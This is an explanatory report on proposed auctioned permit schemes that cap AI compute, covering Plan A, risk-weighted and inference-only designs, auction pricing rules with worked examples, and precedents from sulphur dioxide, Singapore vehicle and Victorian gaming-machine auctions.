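# Auctioned compute permits: how the price is set and when evading the cap pays

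## What is an auctioned compute permit scheme?

An auctioned compute permit scheme is a proposed regulation that would limit artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting the computing power it uses. A regulator would cap the total computing power companies may build or use, divide that total into permits, and sell them to the highest bidders. Companies with more permits than they need could sell the extra ones. The idea comes from carbon markets, in which a government limits total emissions and polluters trade the right to emit.

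No government appears to have such a scheme in force as of October 2026. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a September 2026 survey by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, treats compute permits as a proposal. Governments have regulated compute in other ways. The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both used quantities of compute to monitor AI risk, as Bornstein and Bedi note in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026); President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. US export controls restrict which foreign buyers can obtain advanced chips. None of these rules caps total compute or creates a permit that one company could sell to another.

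### What a permit counts

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Training produces a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training runs are approaching 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Bornstein and Bedi. They estimate that an average chatbot query takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a model with half a trillion parameters. At 2.5 billion queries a day, their figure for OpenAI, a year of queries takes roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the total for one of those training runs. A cap on only training or only inference would therefore leave much of the compute uncapped.

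Regulators could also count chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or chips. Chips differ in speed, so they are usually counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing performance.

Converting between chip-hours and FLOP requires an assumption about how efficiently a company uses its hardware. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, one chip-hour yields 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP then takes about 700 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for about 290 days. A developer that raises its utilisation from 40% to 50% gets a quarter more training out of each chip-hour permit, but no more out of a permit written in FLOP.

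### From the cap to the penalty

Suppose a regulator sets a legal limit, or cap, of 10 billion chip-hours on total compute for the coming year. It issues 10,000 permits, each good for one million chip-hours, and auctions them to developers, who state how many they want and what they would pay.

Suppose a developer wins 400 permits at auction, then cancels a training run and sells 50 of them to a rival. The sale changes who may use the compute but not the total amount allowed. The main attraction of trading is that the regulator can set that total without knowing which company has the best use for the compute.

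Meanwhile, meters in the data centres record use. At the end of the year the developer must hand over one permit for every million chip-hours used, and the regulator cancels those permits so that nobody can use them twice. The meters show 380 million chip-hours, so the developer is 30 permits short and pays a penalty for each. The regulator may also make it buy the missing 30 from the next year's supply. Without that rule, the penalty works as a price for extra compute, and total use can exceed the cap for as long as companies are willing to pay.

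The scheme depends on the meters. A company that runs unmetered chips has, on record, no shortfall and owes no permits for them. Using or building capped compute without a permit is evasion, and the regulator can punish only the evasion it finds.

### Permits for chips and permits for use

The regulator in this example limits how much chips are used, but it could limit the number of chips instead. Economists call the number of chips in a country a stock, which is a quantity at a given moment, and the chip-hours run in a year a flow, which is a quantity per period of time. Whether the regulator limits the stock or the flow determines most of what it has to measure.

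| | Stock permit | Flow permit |
|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Building or owning one chip, counted in H100-equivalents | A set number of operations or chip-hours in one period |
| What the regulator must measure | Chips made, their performance, their owners and locations, chips scrapped | Hours run or operations performed at every covered site, and their purpose if only some uses count |
| When | At manufacture, sale and scrapping, with checks in between | Throughout the period |
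| What stays free | How hard the owner runs the chip, and for what | How many chips a company keeps idle |

Chips are easiest to count where they are made, because so few factories make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Counting gets harder once chips leave the factory, because chips sold before the scheme began must also be registered, and the regulator has to know that registered chips are still where their owners reported them. The regulator can check this with inspections, or with chips that report their own location, if nobody can fake the reports.

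A flow permit requires more continuous measurement, though some of the equipment exists. Joel Christoph notes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) that cloud providers already track usage to the GPU-hour, meaning an hour on one graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip. This helps with rented compute, but a developer that owns its data centre has no customer bills to check, so a regulator would have to inspect its logs or install its own meters. A chip-hour count also does not show whether the chip was training a new model or answering queries, so a scheme that covers only one of these needs evidence about the work itself.

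If the rules ever lapse, chip owners under a flow cap can switch on their spare chips the same day, while under a stock cap somebody has to build the extra chips first.

The regulator must decide which chips count toward the cap. Plan A, a proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would mainly regulate specialised AI chips and leave consumer devices alone. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, governments would reconsider this if production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice current levels. They could then extend the permits to consumer chips, require designs that cannot train AI, or require permits only for consumer chips without such a design.

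### Plan A: permits to build

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. The new scenario is a year-by-year account of what governments ought to do, which the group describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan is meant to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which in the scenario arrives in 2040 but would have arrived in 2030 without action by the American and Chinese governments. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the aim as ensuring that the disruption from highly capable AI does not outweigh the benefits.

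Auctioned permits are a late and fairly small part of Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan's text, describes the sequence. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones (nearly all of them, by the planners' estimate) and move them into data centres that each side may audit. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. By the 2030s, AI is driving economic growth so fast that the growth becomes a danger. By the essay's calculation, if one country grew by 150% a year and the other by 100%, the first would be nine times larger than the second after ten years and could crush it.

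In the scenario that Growiec and colleagues quote, the countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap their total production of robots and compute. Permits to build either one are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded". These are stock permits, since the holder buys the right to build a machine. The cap is loose by ordinary standards, since it lets production grow fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years. In the scenario, the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for 2032.

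The capability ceiling and the audits, more than the compute cap, are supposed to keep dangerous AI from being built. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised this arrangement because Plan A lets a huge quantity of compute accumulate while the rules keep it away from research into stronger AI. If the agreement collapsed, governments could redirect all of it to that research at once. He calls this "dry tinder". *Additional research for Plan A*, a supplement by the plan's creators, responds to this objection by suggesting a variant that limits capabilities mainly by limiting compute, and acknowledges that this would be more enforceable. The permit scheme would then be the main safeguard, so its price and its policing would matter far more than they do in the published plan.

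The state would pay out the permit revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues therefore classify the scheme as a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income, because a few owners keep the compute and robots and only part of the income is shared. This is a reasonable description of where the money goes, but it leaves out the cap. A tax sets a price and lets companies choose how much to build, whereas a permit scheme sets the quantity and lets the price move. Their model has no limit on quantity, so it can help assess inequality under Plan A but not whether the permits would restrain growth.

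### Christoph: permits weighted by risk

Christoph instead objects that spending on safety is largely voluntary, and that good intentions have not changed what developers gain or lose by it. He wants to turn safety into a cost that a company can lower by its own effort.

In Christoph's scheme, the regulator first decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It then caps the compute available for those runs in each period, so the permits are flow permits. Independent evaluators assess each developer, and their findings help determine a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs. Christoph gives no figures, but as an example, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits for a run of 100 units of compute, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need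 150.

The article does not mention that, with multipliers, a fixed number of permits no longer fixes the amount of compute. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, 100 permits would cover 125 units of compute. This may be acceptable for Christoph's purpose, because the extra compute goes to developers whom evaluators consider safer. A regulator that wanted a firm limit on the total would have to reduce the number of permits as the multipliers fell. Developers would also have a strong reason to contest the evaluators' judgements, because a lot of money would depend on them.

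Enforcement would rest on random audits and escalating penalties. Christoph's aim is "to make compliance cheaper than evasion", not to police every run as it happens. Auction revenue would pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them, which he presents as a way to give poorer countries some say over AI. He does not specify an auction format.

He acknowledges that compute is not the same thing as harm, that developers might split a large training run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, and that the monitoring might turn into government surveillance of private innovation. Carbon markets, on which he models the scheme, took years to calibrate and at first handed out too many permits.

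### Bornstein and Bedi: free allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade scheme without an auction. They want AI companies to become more efficient, both to cut emissions and to give academics and smaller companies a chance to compete. Their scheme covers only inference, and only at companies above a set level of FLOP use. They exclude training because they think a blanket cap on development would be harsh and would damage research.

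Each of these companies receives free allowances every year, in units of electrical power. Its allocation is *A* = *O* × *B* × *C*, where *O* is its recent FLOP use, *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and *C* is an adjustment that the regulator can set for each company. A company that needs *E* watts per FLOP can then perform *A*/*E* FLOP. If *C* is 1, a company at the benchmark can perform as many FLOP as before. One that needs 20% less power per FLOP than the benchmark can perform 25% more, or sell its surplus allowances.

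This is a weaker limit than the word "cap" suggests, because each company's allocation rises with its own past use. If the whole industry grows, the total supply of allowances grows too, unless the regulator tightens the benchmark fast enough. Companies also have some reason to use more compute this year so that they receive more allowances later.

The paper's mathematical result still helps in thinking about auctions. Bornstein and Bedi assume that a company using *x* FLOP suffers a loss from imperfect performance of *x*^(−*k*), which shrinks as *x* grows, and pays a running cost of *a* per FLOP. Without a scheme, the company's best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). When it can also buy or sell the right to compute at *b* per FLOP, its best choice is (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), which is always smaller. With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

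The number of free allowances does not appear in that formula. A company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so the allowance costs it *b* whether the company bought it at auction or got it free. In this model, free allocation changes who keeps the money but not how much compute a company uses. The model shows how one company responds to a given price *b*, but not how that price is set or whether it would bring total use down to a chosen level.

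### Objections to capping compute at all

The most common objection is slower growth. Bornstein and Bedi report an estimate by Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto that regulatory restrictions reduced economic growth by around 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. That figure covers all regulation, so it is of little use for estimating the economic cost of a compute cap, which depends on how far the cap is below demand and what the compute it prevents would have produced.

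Plan A's defenders reply that their slowed-down world would still grow faster than any economy in history. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, puts growth under the plan at 50% for 2032, while Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about the plan, give about 85% by 2032–33. Critics dispute the assumptions behind such figures, including how quickly new technology would spread. The reply depends on AI being as powerful as the forecasters expect, and *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges this. But if AI turns out to be much weaker, companies may not want compute to grow fourfold a year, and a cap at that level would have little effect on them.

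Another worry is that a compute cap may not limit AI capabilities for long, because chips and algorithms improve every year. The same essay warns that an AI which needs a city-sized data centre today might later need only a university's hardware. A cap may even speed up these improvements. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US export controls pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, which they count as a success. But such methods would weaken a cap meant to slow AI down, and the government would have to keep tightening it to compensate.

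On national security, opponents argue that a country that caps its own compute lets its rivals take the lead. The White House made this argument in 2025, when it wrote that American companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the country was to keep its lead in AI. The argument is strong against a cap in one country alone, especially as companies could move their data centres abroad. It is weaker against a joint cap like Plan A's, provided that each side can check that the other is complying.

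The burden on small firms depends heavily on the scheme's design. Rules tend to carry fixed costs, and Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that companies spend up to $35,000 a year on complying with the EU's AI Act, before certification. A size threshold would spare the smallest firms. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme is meant to help small companies by letting them sell spare allowances to wasteful rivals, but only companies above the threshold receive allowances, so a university laboratory or a new start-up would have none to sell. An auction removes the free allowances, so a small developer subject to the cap has to pay for its permits before it earns anything from the compute, and it bids against the largest companies in the industry.

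## How does an auction set one price for a fixed number of permits?

Suppose eight AI developers each want one compute permit, and the regulator has five to sell. The developers would pay at most 100, 90, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 respectively (all prices in this example are in millions of dollars). The regulator does not know these amounts, but it can still find a price by working out how many developers would buy at each possible price.

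| Price | Permits wanted | Permits offered (Q) | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 25 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 35 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 55 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Excess demand is the number of permits wanted minus the number offered. At a price of 10 it is 3, because all eight developers want a permit and only five are offered. Each developer drops out when the price passes the value it places on a permit. Between 40 and 50, exactly five developers remain, so any price in that range is a clearing price, at which the number wanted equals the number offered.

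A price at either end of the range also works if the regulator can settle ties. At exactly 40, the developer who values a permit at 40 neither gains nor loses by buying one, so five or six developers might want a permit. At exactly 50, the same is true of the developer who values a permit at 50, so four or five might want one.

The same five developers get the permits at every price in the range. The permits are worth 370 in total to them, more than to any other five developers. Raising the price from 40 to 50 only transfers 50 in total from the developers to the regulator. The rule for setting the price still matters because bidders know it in advance and adjust their bids to it.

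In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same price, and two rules for setting it are common. The Qth-highest-bid rule sets the price at the lowest winning bid, while the highest-losing-bid rule sets it at the highest bid that wins no permit. If all eight developers bid their true values, the price is 50 under the Qth-highest-bid rule and 40 under the highest-losing-bid rule. If the regulator tightens the cap and sells only three permits, the prices rise to 70 and 60.

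In a real auction, most bidders would want more than one permit, so each would submit a schedule of how many it wants at each price. *Tradeable Carbon Permit Auctions* (Cramton and Kerr, 2002) describes how the auctioneer adds up these schedules and finds the price at which total demand equals supply. Bids above that price win, bids below it lose, and bidders at exactly that price share the remaining permits.

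### Why the highest losing bid encourages honesty

When each bidder wants one permit, no bidder can do better than bid its true value under the highest-losing-bid rule. The proof is short.

Suppose a permit is worth *v* to one developer, and let *c* be the fifth-highest of the other seven bids. If the developer bids more than *c*, it wins a permit along with the four highest of the other bidders. The highest losing bid is then *c*, so the developer pays *c*. If it bids less than *c*, five others have outbid it, so it gets no permit and pays nothing.

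The developer's own bid therefore has no effect on *c*. It only determines whether the developer buys at that price, which is profitable exactly when *v* is greater than *c*. A developer who bids *v* buys whenever it is profitable and never at a loss. A higher bid changes the result only when *c* lies between *v* and the bid, and then the developer pays more than the permit is worth. A lower bid changes the result only when *c* lies between the bid and *v*, and then the developer misses a profitable purchase. If *c* equals *v*, winning and losing are equally good.

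Economists call truthful bidding a dominant strategy here because it is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the other bidders do. In the example, *c* is 40 for the bidder who values a permit at 50, so it pays 40 whether it bids 41, 50 or 500. For the bidder who values a permit at 40, *c* is 50. It could win only by bidding more than 50, and would then lose 10.

A small developer can therefore bid sensibly without studying its rivals. The regulator also learns from the losing bids how much more compute developers would have bought at lower prices.

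The rule is a special case of a pricing method that the economist William Vickrey proposed in 1961. Cramton and Kerr explain that each winner pays what its permits would have been worth to the losing bidders who valued them most. If any winner in the example dropped out, its permit would go to the bidder who values one at 40, so every winner pays 40. The proof fails once a bidder wants several permits, because one of its own losing bids could then set the price of the permits it wins.

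### Shading under the lowest winning bid

Under the Qth-highest-bid rule, a winner's own bid can set the price. If the bidder who values a permit at 50 bids 50, it wins and pays 50, for a profit of zero. If it bids 41 instead, its bid is still the fifth-highest because the next bid is 40. The price falls to 41 and it makes a profit of 9. Bidding less than a permit is worth is called bid shading. Here it also saves each of the other four winners 9, and the regulator's revenue drops from 250 to 205.

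Shading is risky because the bidder does not know the other bids. If it guesses that the next bid is 34 and bids 35, it loses its permit to the bidder who values one at 40. The five permits are then worth 10 less in total to the developers who hold them than they could have been. This misallocation is a better reason to worry about shading than the lost revenue, which is money that stays with the winners instead of going to the state.

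Any of the five winners could try the same trick, but those with high values have more to lose. The bidder who values a permit at 100 can bring the price down to 41 by bidding 41. But if a rival unexpectedly bids more, that bidder may lose a profit of about 50 while trying to save 9.

Shading matters less when there are more bidders. No winner can lower the price below the highest losing bid, so the most that shading can save is the gap between the lowest winning value and the highest losing one. If *n* bidders have values distributed uniformly at random between 0 and 100, the average gap between neighbouring values is 100/(*n* + 1). That is about 11 for eight bidders, 1 for a hundred and 0.1 for a thousand. Each bidder is also less likely to set the price. If 500 winners each want one permit, only one of them has the lowest winning bid.

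A similar result holds when there are sellers as well as buyers. Cason (2010), in *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?*, cites Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), who showed that traders under a uniform price have good reason to reveal their values almost fully. With hundreds of small bidders, then, the choice between the two uniform-price rules hardly matters. It could matter in a compute auction, where there might be closer to eight serious bidders.

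### Paying what you bid

In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays its own bid. If the five winners in the example bid their true values, the auction would raise 100 + 90 + 70 + 60 + 50 = 370, compared with 250 if they all paid the lowest winning bid.

But a developer that pays its full value makes no profit, so it has no reason to bid truthfully. Its best plan is to guess the lowest winning bid and bid slightly above it. If the developers knew one another's values, each winner would bid about 41 and the auction would raise about 205.

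Without that knowledge, each developer has to weigh paying less against a greater chance of losing. Suppose each developer knows only its own value, and that the others' values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. It must again beat *c*, the fifth-highest of the seven other bids. In equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing its strategy alone, each developer bids the average of the fifth-highest rival value, counting only the cases in which that value is below its own. The winners in the example bid 37.5, 37.5, 36.4, 34.3 and 30.9. The bidders worth 100 and 90 bid almost the same because both are nearly certain to win and neither wants to pay more than it must.

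Those bids raise about 177, less than the 200 that the highest-losing-bid rule raises from the same developers, but the difference is specific to these eight values. Over many auctions with values drawn the same way, both formats raise 167 on average, as does the Qth-highest-bid rule once bidders shade their bids.

This is an instance of the revenue equivalence theorem. Let *U*(*v*) be the expected profit of a bidder with value *v*, and *P*(*v*) its chance of winning. In equilibrium, a small increase in value raises expected profit at the rate *P*(*v*), so *U*(*v*) is *U*(0) plus the sum of *P* over all values from 0 to *v*. If two auctions always give the permits to the bidders with the highest values, *P* is the same in both. If a bidder with a value of zero also expects no profit in either, *U* is the same too. The bidder's expected payment, *v* × *P*(*v*) − *U*(*v*), is therefore the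 same in both auctions, and so is the seller's expected revenue.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each bidder wants one permit and knows what it is worth to them. These values are independent and come from the same range of possibilities. Bidders care only about average profit, do not collude, and are not short of cash.

Compute permits would break several of these assumptions. A permit's value depends on how profitable AI turns out to be, which all developers have to guess, some with better information than others. The range of values a start-up is likely to place on a permit differs from that of a company with ten million customers, and the start-up may be short of cash. If bidders dislike risk, pay-as-bid tends to raise more, because they bid higher to avoid losing. If a strong bidder expects weak competition, it bids further below its own value and may lose a permit to a rival that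 values it less. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell which format would raise the most from compute permits, though it does show that 370 is the wrong figure to compare with 250.

### The US sulphur dioxide auction

Staff in the US House of Representatives made that comparison around 1990, when Congress was designing a permit market for sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1996) report in *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* that the staff wanted a pay-as-bid auction and were convinced it would raise more money. Schmalensee, who was working on the policy for the Bush administration, spent hours trying to persuade them that buyers would not bid their full values, but they accused him of not understanding basic economics.

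The law gave power companies nearly all of the permits free. Each permit, called an allowance, covered one ton of emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held back about 2.8% of the allowances each year and, from March 1993, auctioned them to the highest bidders. Each winner paid its own bid. In the first auction for allowances usable from 1995, the lowest winning bid was $131, and one company paid $150 each for 10,000 allowances. If the bids had been the same but every winner had paid a uniform price of $131, that company would have paid $190,000 less.

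Pay-as-bid gave regulated electricity companies another reason to bid low. State regulators could refuse to let a company pass on costs to customers if they considered those costs imprudent, and a company that paid more than another at the same auction could be accused of imprudence.

Companies could also offer their own allowances in the auction, with a minimum price. EPA paired the seller asking the least with the highest remaining bidder, who paid the seller the amount bid. Suppose the remaining bids are $60 and $50, and a company would lose money by selling for less than $45. If it asks for $45, a rival asking less gets the $60. If it asks for $20, it may get the $60 itself, but if the bids turn out lower, it may have to sell for $30. Cason notes that sellers in experiments on these rules sometimes sold at a loss.

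Cason and Plott (1996), in *EPA's New Emissions Trading Mechanism*, ran twelve laboratory markets to compare the EPA auction with a uniform-price one. Under the uniform price, people captured more of the possible gains from trade and bid closer to their true values. Prices were also more accurate and adjusted faster when conditions changed. Under the EPA rules, both buyers and sellers understated their values, which pushed prices down.

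The experiment compared two packages of rules, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from pay-as-bid pricing and how much from the unusual matching of sellers. A compute regulator selling its own permits would have no reason to copy the matching. In other laboratory markets, where participants could save permits and trade them after the auction, uniform and pay-as-bid pricing were equally efficient.

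Trading outside the auction also mattered in the actual sulphur dioxide market. Joskow and colleagues argue that if buyers can get allowances elsewhere at a known market price, nobody will bid more than that price and no seller will take less, so the auction rules have almost no effect. In 1993 the outside market was still thin, and reported private trades were at $178 and $205, well above the auction price of $131. By 1995 and 1996, auction prices were almost identical to the prices brokers published.

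This defence would be weaker for the first compute auction. The sulphur dioxide auction was a small addition to a market where companies already held allowances. A government that auctioned all of its compute permits would start without a private market or a published price. Joskow and colleagues accept that the flaws could matter more if an auction were the only place to trade.

The US General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, recommended a uniform price in 1994. According to Cason, EPA concluded that the law allowed the change, asked for comments and then kept its rules.

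In later auctions, bidders tried to bid just above the lowest winning bid. In EPA's *2012 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2012), 13 bidders asked for about 400,000 allowances, but only 125,000 were on sale. The highest bid was $10.00 and the lowest winning bid was $0.56. The winning bids averaged $0.67, so most of the allowances must have gone to bidders who offered close to $0.56, and whoever bid $10.00 cannot have bought many.

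Competition then disappeared. EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025) lists a single bid in the sale of allowances for immediate use, which won all 125,000 at one cent each, or $1,250 in total. In March 2026, EPA received no bids (EPA, 2026). When bidders want no more permits than are on offer, even at a price of zero, no pricing rule can produce a positive price from the bids. A reserve price could, but the law does not let EPA set one (EPA, 2026).

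### Sealed bids and the ascending clock

All the auctions described so far use sealed bids, which bidders submit once without seeing other bids. Among sealed-bid formats, Cramton and Kerr prefer a uniform price for carbon permits. A uniform price is simple for small bidders, who also benefit when larger bidders hold the price down. Pay-as-bid instead favours companies that can afford to forecast the price.

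Overall, though, they recommend an ascending-clock auction every quarter. The auctioneer announces a low price, and bidders state how many permits they want at that price. If they want more than are available, the auctioneer raises the price and asks again, until demand no longer exceeds supply.

In the eight-bidder example, the clock might start at 10. The bidders who value a permit at 20, 30 and 40 each leave when the price reaches their value. Five bidders then remain and each pays 40, the same price as under the highest-losing-bid rule. Each bidder does best by staying until the price reaches its value, because leaving earlier risks missing a profitable permit and staying longer risks buying at a loss. The bidder who values a permit at 100 never has to tell anyone that it would have paid more than 40.

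A large price step can leave permits unsold. If the clock jumps from 35 to 55, demand falls from six permits to four, and one of the five available is left over. The auctioneer then needs another rule, such as letting bidders name the exact price between 35 and 55 at which they would drop out.

Cramton and Kerr's main argument for the clock is that bidders learn from one another as the price rises. Suppose a developer thinks a permit is worth 60, based on its forecast of demand for AI services. If several well-informed rivals leave at 25, it has reason to think its forecast is too optimistic. In a sealed-bid auction, it would find this out only after bidding. Bidders may therefore bid lower from the start if they fear winning because they overestimated the value, which economists call the winner's curse. This argument probably applies to compute at least as well as to carbon, because companies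 could resell compute permits and would all be guessing at the same future market.

A drawback of open bidding is that rivals can watch one another and coordinate. Cramton and Kerr thought market power would be negligible in their carbon auction because it would have had more than 1,700 buyers, the largest needing only 5.6% of the permits. A compute auction dominated by a few developers would not have that protection.

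### Singapore's vehicle certificates

Singapore has sold vehicle permits through a version of the ascending auction since 2002. Anyone registering a vehicle must first obtain a Certificate of Entitlement, which lasts ten years. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) announces how many it will issue in each vehicle category and holds auctions twice a month. It previously used sealed bids, then tried one sealed-bid and one open auction a month in February and March 2002, and moved entirely to open bidding in April.

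Each bidder enters the most it is willing to pay. A computer then raises each bid one dollar at a time up to that limit, according to a buyers' guide from the insurer Budget Direct Insurance. The guide and the personal-finance site DollarsAndSense both give the current price as the highest unsuccessful bid plus one dollar. Bidders can see this price during the auction, and those who drop out can raise their limits. All winners pay the final price.

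The official results in LTA's *COE Bidding Results 2026* (2026) fit this description. They include prices of S$80,001 and S$121,001, as one would expect if the best losing bids were round numbers. The extra dollar makes no practical difference to bidding. In the eight-bidder auction, the price would be $40,000,001, and a winner still could not reduce it by bidding less.

The rule can leave permits unsold when bidders tie. LTA's *COE Open Bidding* (2026) reports that 497 people bid for 261 certificates in the open category in early June. Only 238 won, at S$129,000, and 23 certificates went unused. Probably at least 24 people had bid exactly S$128,999. Including them would have exceeded the quota, so the price rose by a dollar and excluded them all. A compute regulator that received a few large bids at the same price could leave a noticeable part of its cap unsold in this way, unless it split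 the remaining permits among the tied bidders or drew lots.

Competition for a fixed supply pushed the price of a certificate for a smaller car to a record S$139,001 on 4 November 2026, when there were 2,018 bids for 1,189 certificates, according to The Straits Times' *Cat A COE premium hits all-time high of $139,001*. An LTA spokesperson attributed the high prices to demand for electric cars and a recent motor show. At the next auction, two weeks later, the price fell to S$130,100, according to CNA's *COE premiums close mostly lower in latest bidding exercise*.

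The record price also exposed a weakness of selling related permits in separate auctions. On 4 November, certificates in the open category cost S$135,998. Buyers can use an open certificate for any vehicle except a motorcycle, including a small car, so it should be worth at least as much as a small-car certificate. Yet it sold for S$3,003 less, the first time this had happened. Some small-car buyers would have paid less in the open auction, but they could not know the final prices when they chose where to bid. Two weeks later, the open certificate was again more expensive. If a compute regulator sold general permits alongside permits valid only for training, the same kind of mismatch could occur.

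### One auction, many limits

An auction in the Australian state of Victoria avoided this problem by calculating all the prices together. In May 2010 the state sold 18,788 ten-year rights to operate gaming machines, such as slot machines. It limited the total number, the number in hotels and the number in each of 88 areas. It also treated hotels and social clubs separately in each area, which made 176 connected markets. *The Design, Experimental Laboratory Testing and Implementation of a Large, Multi-Market, Policy* (Plott, Cason and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team based at the California Institute of Technology designed the auction. The auction finished in one day and raised more than $600 million.

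Bidding took 63 rounds. In each round, venues stated how many rights they would buy at different prices. A computer then found which allocation within all the limits had the greatest total value according to the bids. It announced provisional prices and told each venue what it would win if the auction stopped there. Venues that wanted more could raise their bids, and the auction closed when few venues were still doing so.

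The designers set the price at the lowest winning bid because they thought bidders would find it easier to understand than the highest losing bid. They acknowledged that, under this rule, truthful bidding was no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy. They believed the repeated rounds made up for much of this loss, because a venue that wanted another machine at the announced price had to bid above that price to get it, which revealed the part of its demand that mattered for setting the price. The venue could still hide how much more it would have paid for the machines it was already winning.

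They also had to choose a price within the range of clearing prices. The computer added a tiny quantity to every bid, so that demand slightly exceeded supply whenever the two would otherwise have been equal. In the eight-bidder example, demand at a price of 45 would then be slightly more than five permits, so the price would have to rise to 50. A later version of their paper, *General Equilibrium Methodology Applied to the Design, Implementation and Performance Evaluation of* (Plott, Cason and colleagues, 2022), describes the adjustment as "essentially picking the best price for the seller".

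With so many bidders, however, the range of possible prices was small. In areas where no local limit applied, hotels bought 10,356 rights at $33,350 each. Venues wanted 20 rights at exactly that price but only 14 were left, so some of those bids won and others lost. The lowest winning bid therefore equalled the highest losing bid, so the two uniform-price rules would have given the same price.

The evidence that the auction allocated the rights well comes mostly from the laboratory. Plott and colleagues ran over 40 experiments, the largest with 160 people trading in 50 markets. Efficiency, the value participants achieved as a share of the most they could have achieved, was typically above 95%. The experimenters could calculate this because they had assigned the values themselves. They couldn't do the same for the actual sale because nobody knows what the rights were worth to Victoria's hotels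 and clubs. They could show only that the final prices balanced supply with the bids and that few venues wanted to change their bids at the end.

The results also show how a limit within a limit affects prices. Clubs in areas without a binding local limit paid $5,500 for each right, while hotels in such areas paid $27,850 more, because the limit on hotel machines was binding and the one on club machines was not. In a compute scheme with a separate limit on training inside its total cap, a training permit would cost the general price, plus a premium if developers wanted more training permits than that limit allowed.

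## How high would the price of a compute permit go?

The eight developers in the earlier auction already knew what a permit was worth to them, but a real developer has to work this out from what it expects to earn from the compute and what the compute costs. Suppose a permit covers one chip-hour. If the developer expects to earn $8 from that hour and a cloud company charges $3 for it, the developer can pay up to $5 for the permit without losing money.

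The price of a permit depends on the least valuable use that still gets one. If that use is worth $6 an hour and the compute costs $3 an hour to supply, a permit sells for $3 an hour.

Users therefore pay $6 for an hour of compute. Half covers the cost of supply, and the other half is scarcity rent, which users pay only because the cap keeps compute scarce. If companies want less compute than the cap allows, the scarcity rent and the permit price are both zero.

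### How much a tighter cap adds

The bids in an auction would reveal the value of the last permitted use, but a regulator would want an estimate before choosing the cap. For that it needs the elasticity of demand, *E*, which is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. Economists call demand inelastic when *E* is below 1.

Suppose that *E* is the same at every price and that compute always costs *r* per chip-hour to supply. Total use at a price *p* is then *A* × *p*^(−*E*), where *A* measures the overall size of demand. Without a cap, users pay *r* and use *A* × *r*^(−*E*). If the cap allows only a fraction *k* of that amount, the new price has to satisfy

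*A* × *p*^(−*E*) = *k* × *A* × *r*^(−*E*)

which gives *p* = *r* × *k*^(−1/*E*). The permit price is this amount minus *r*. With *r* at $3 per chip-hour, permits would cost the following:

| Elasticity (*E*) | Cap at 90% of uncapped use | Cap at 50% | Cap at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.70 | $9.00 | $45.00 |
| 1 | $0.33 | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| 2 | $0.16 | $1.24 | $3.00 |

A regulator that halved compute use could therefore know the quantity exactly and still misjudge the permit price by a factor of seven. The highest prices in the table also hold only if nobody evades the cap, because a company that can safely run unpermitted chips for less than $45 has no reason to pay that much for a permit.

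The permit price also depends on the shape of the demand curve. If demand were a straight line with the same elasticities at the uncapped price, halving use would give permit prices of $3, $1.50 and $0.75. The two curves give similar prices for small cuts, but a regulator planning a large cut would have little evidence about which to use.

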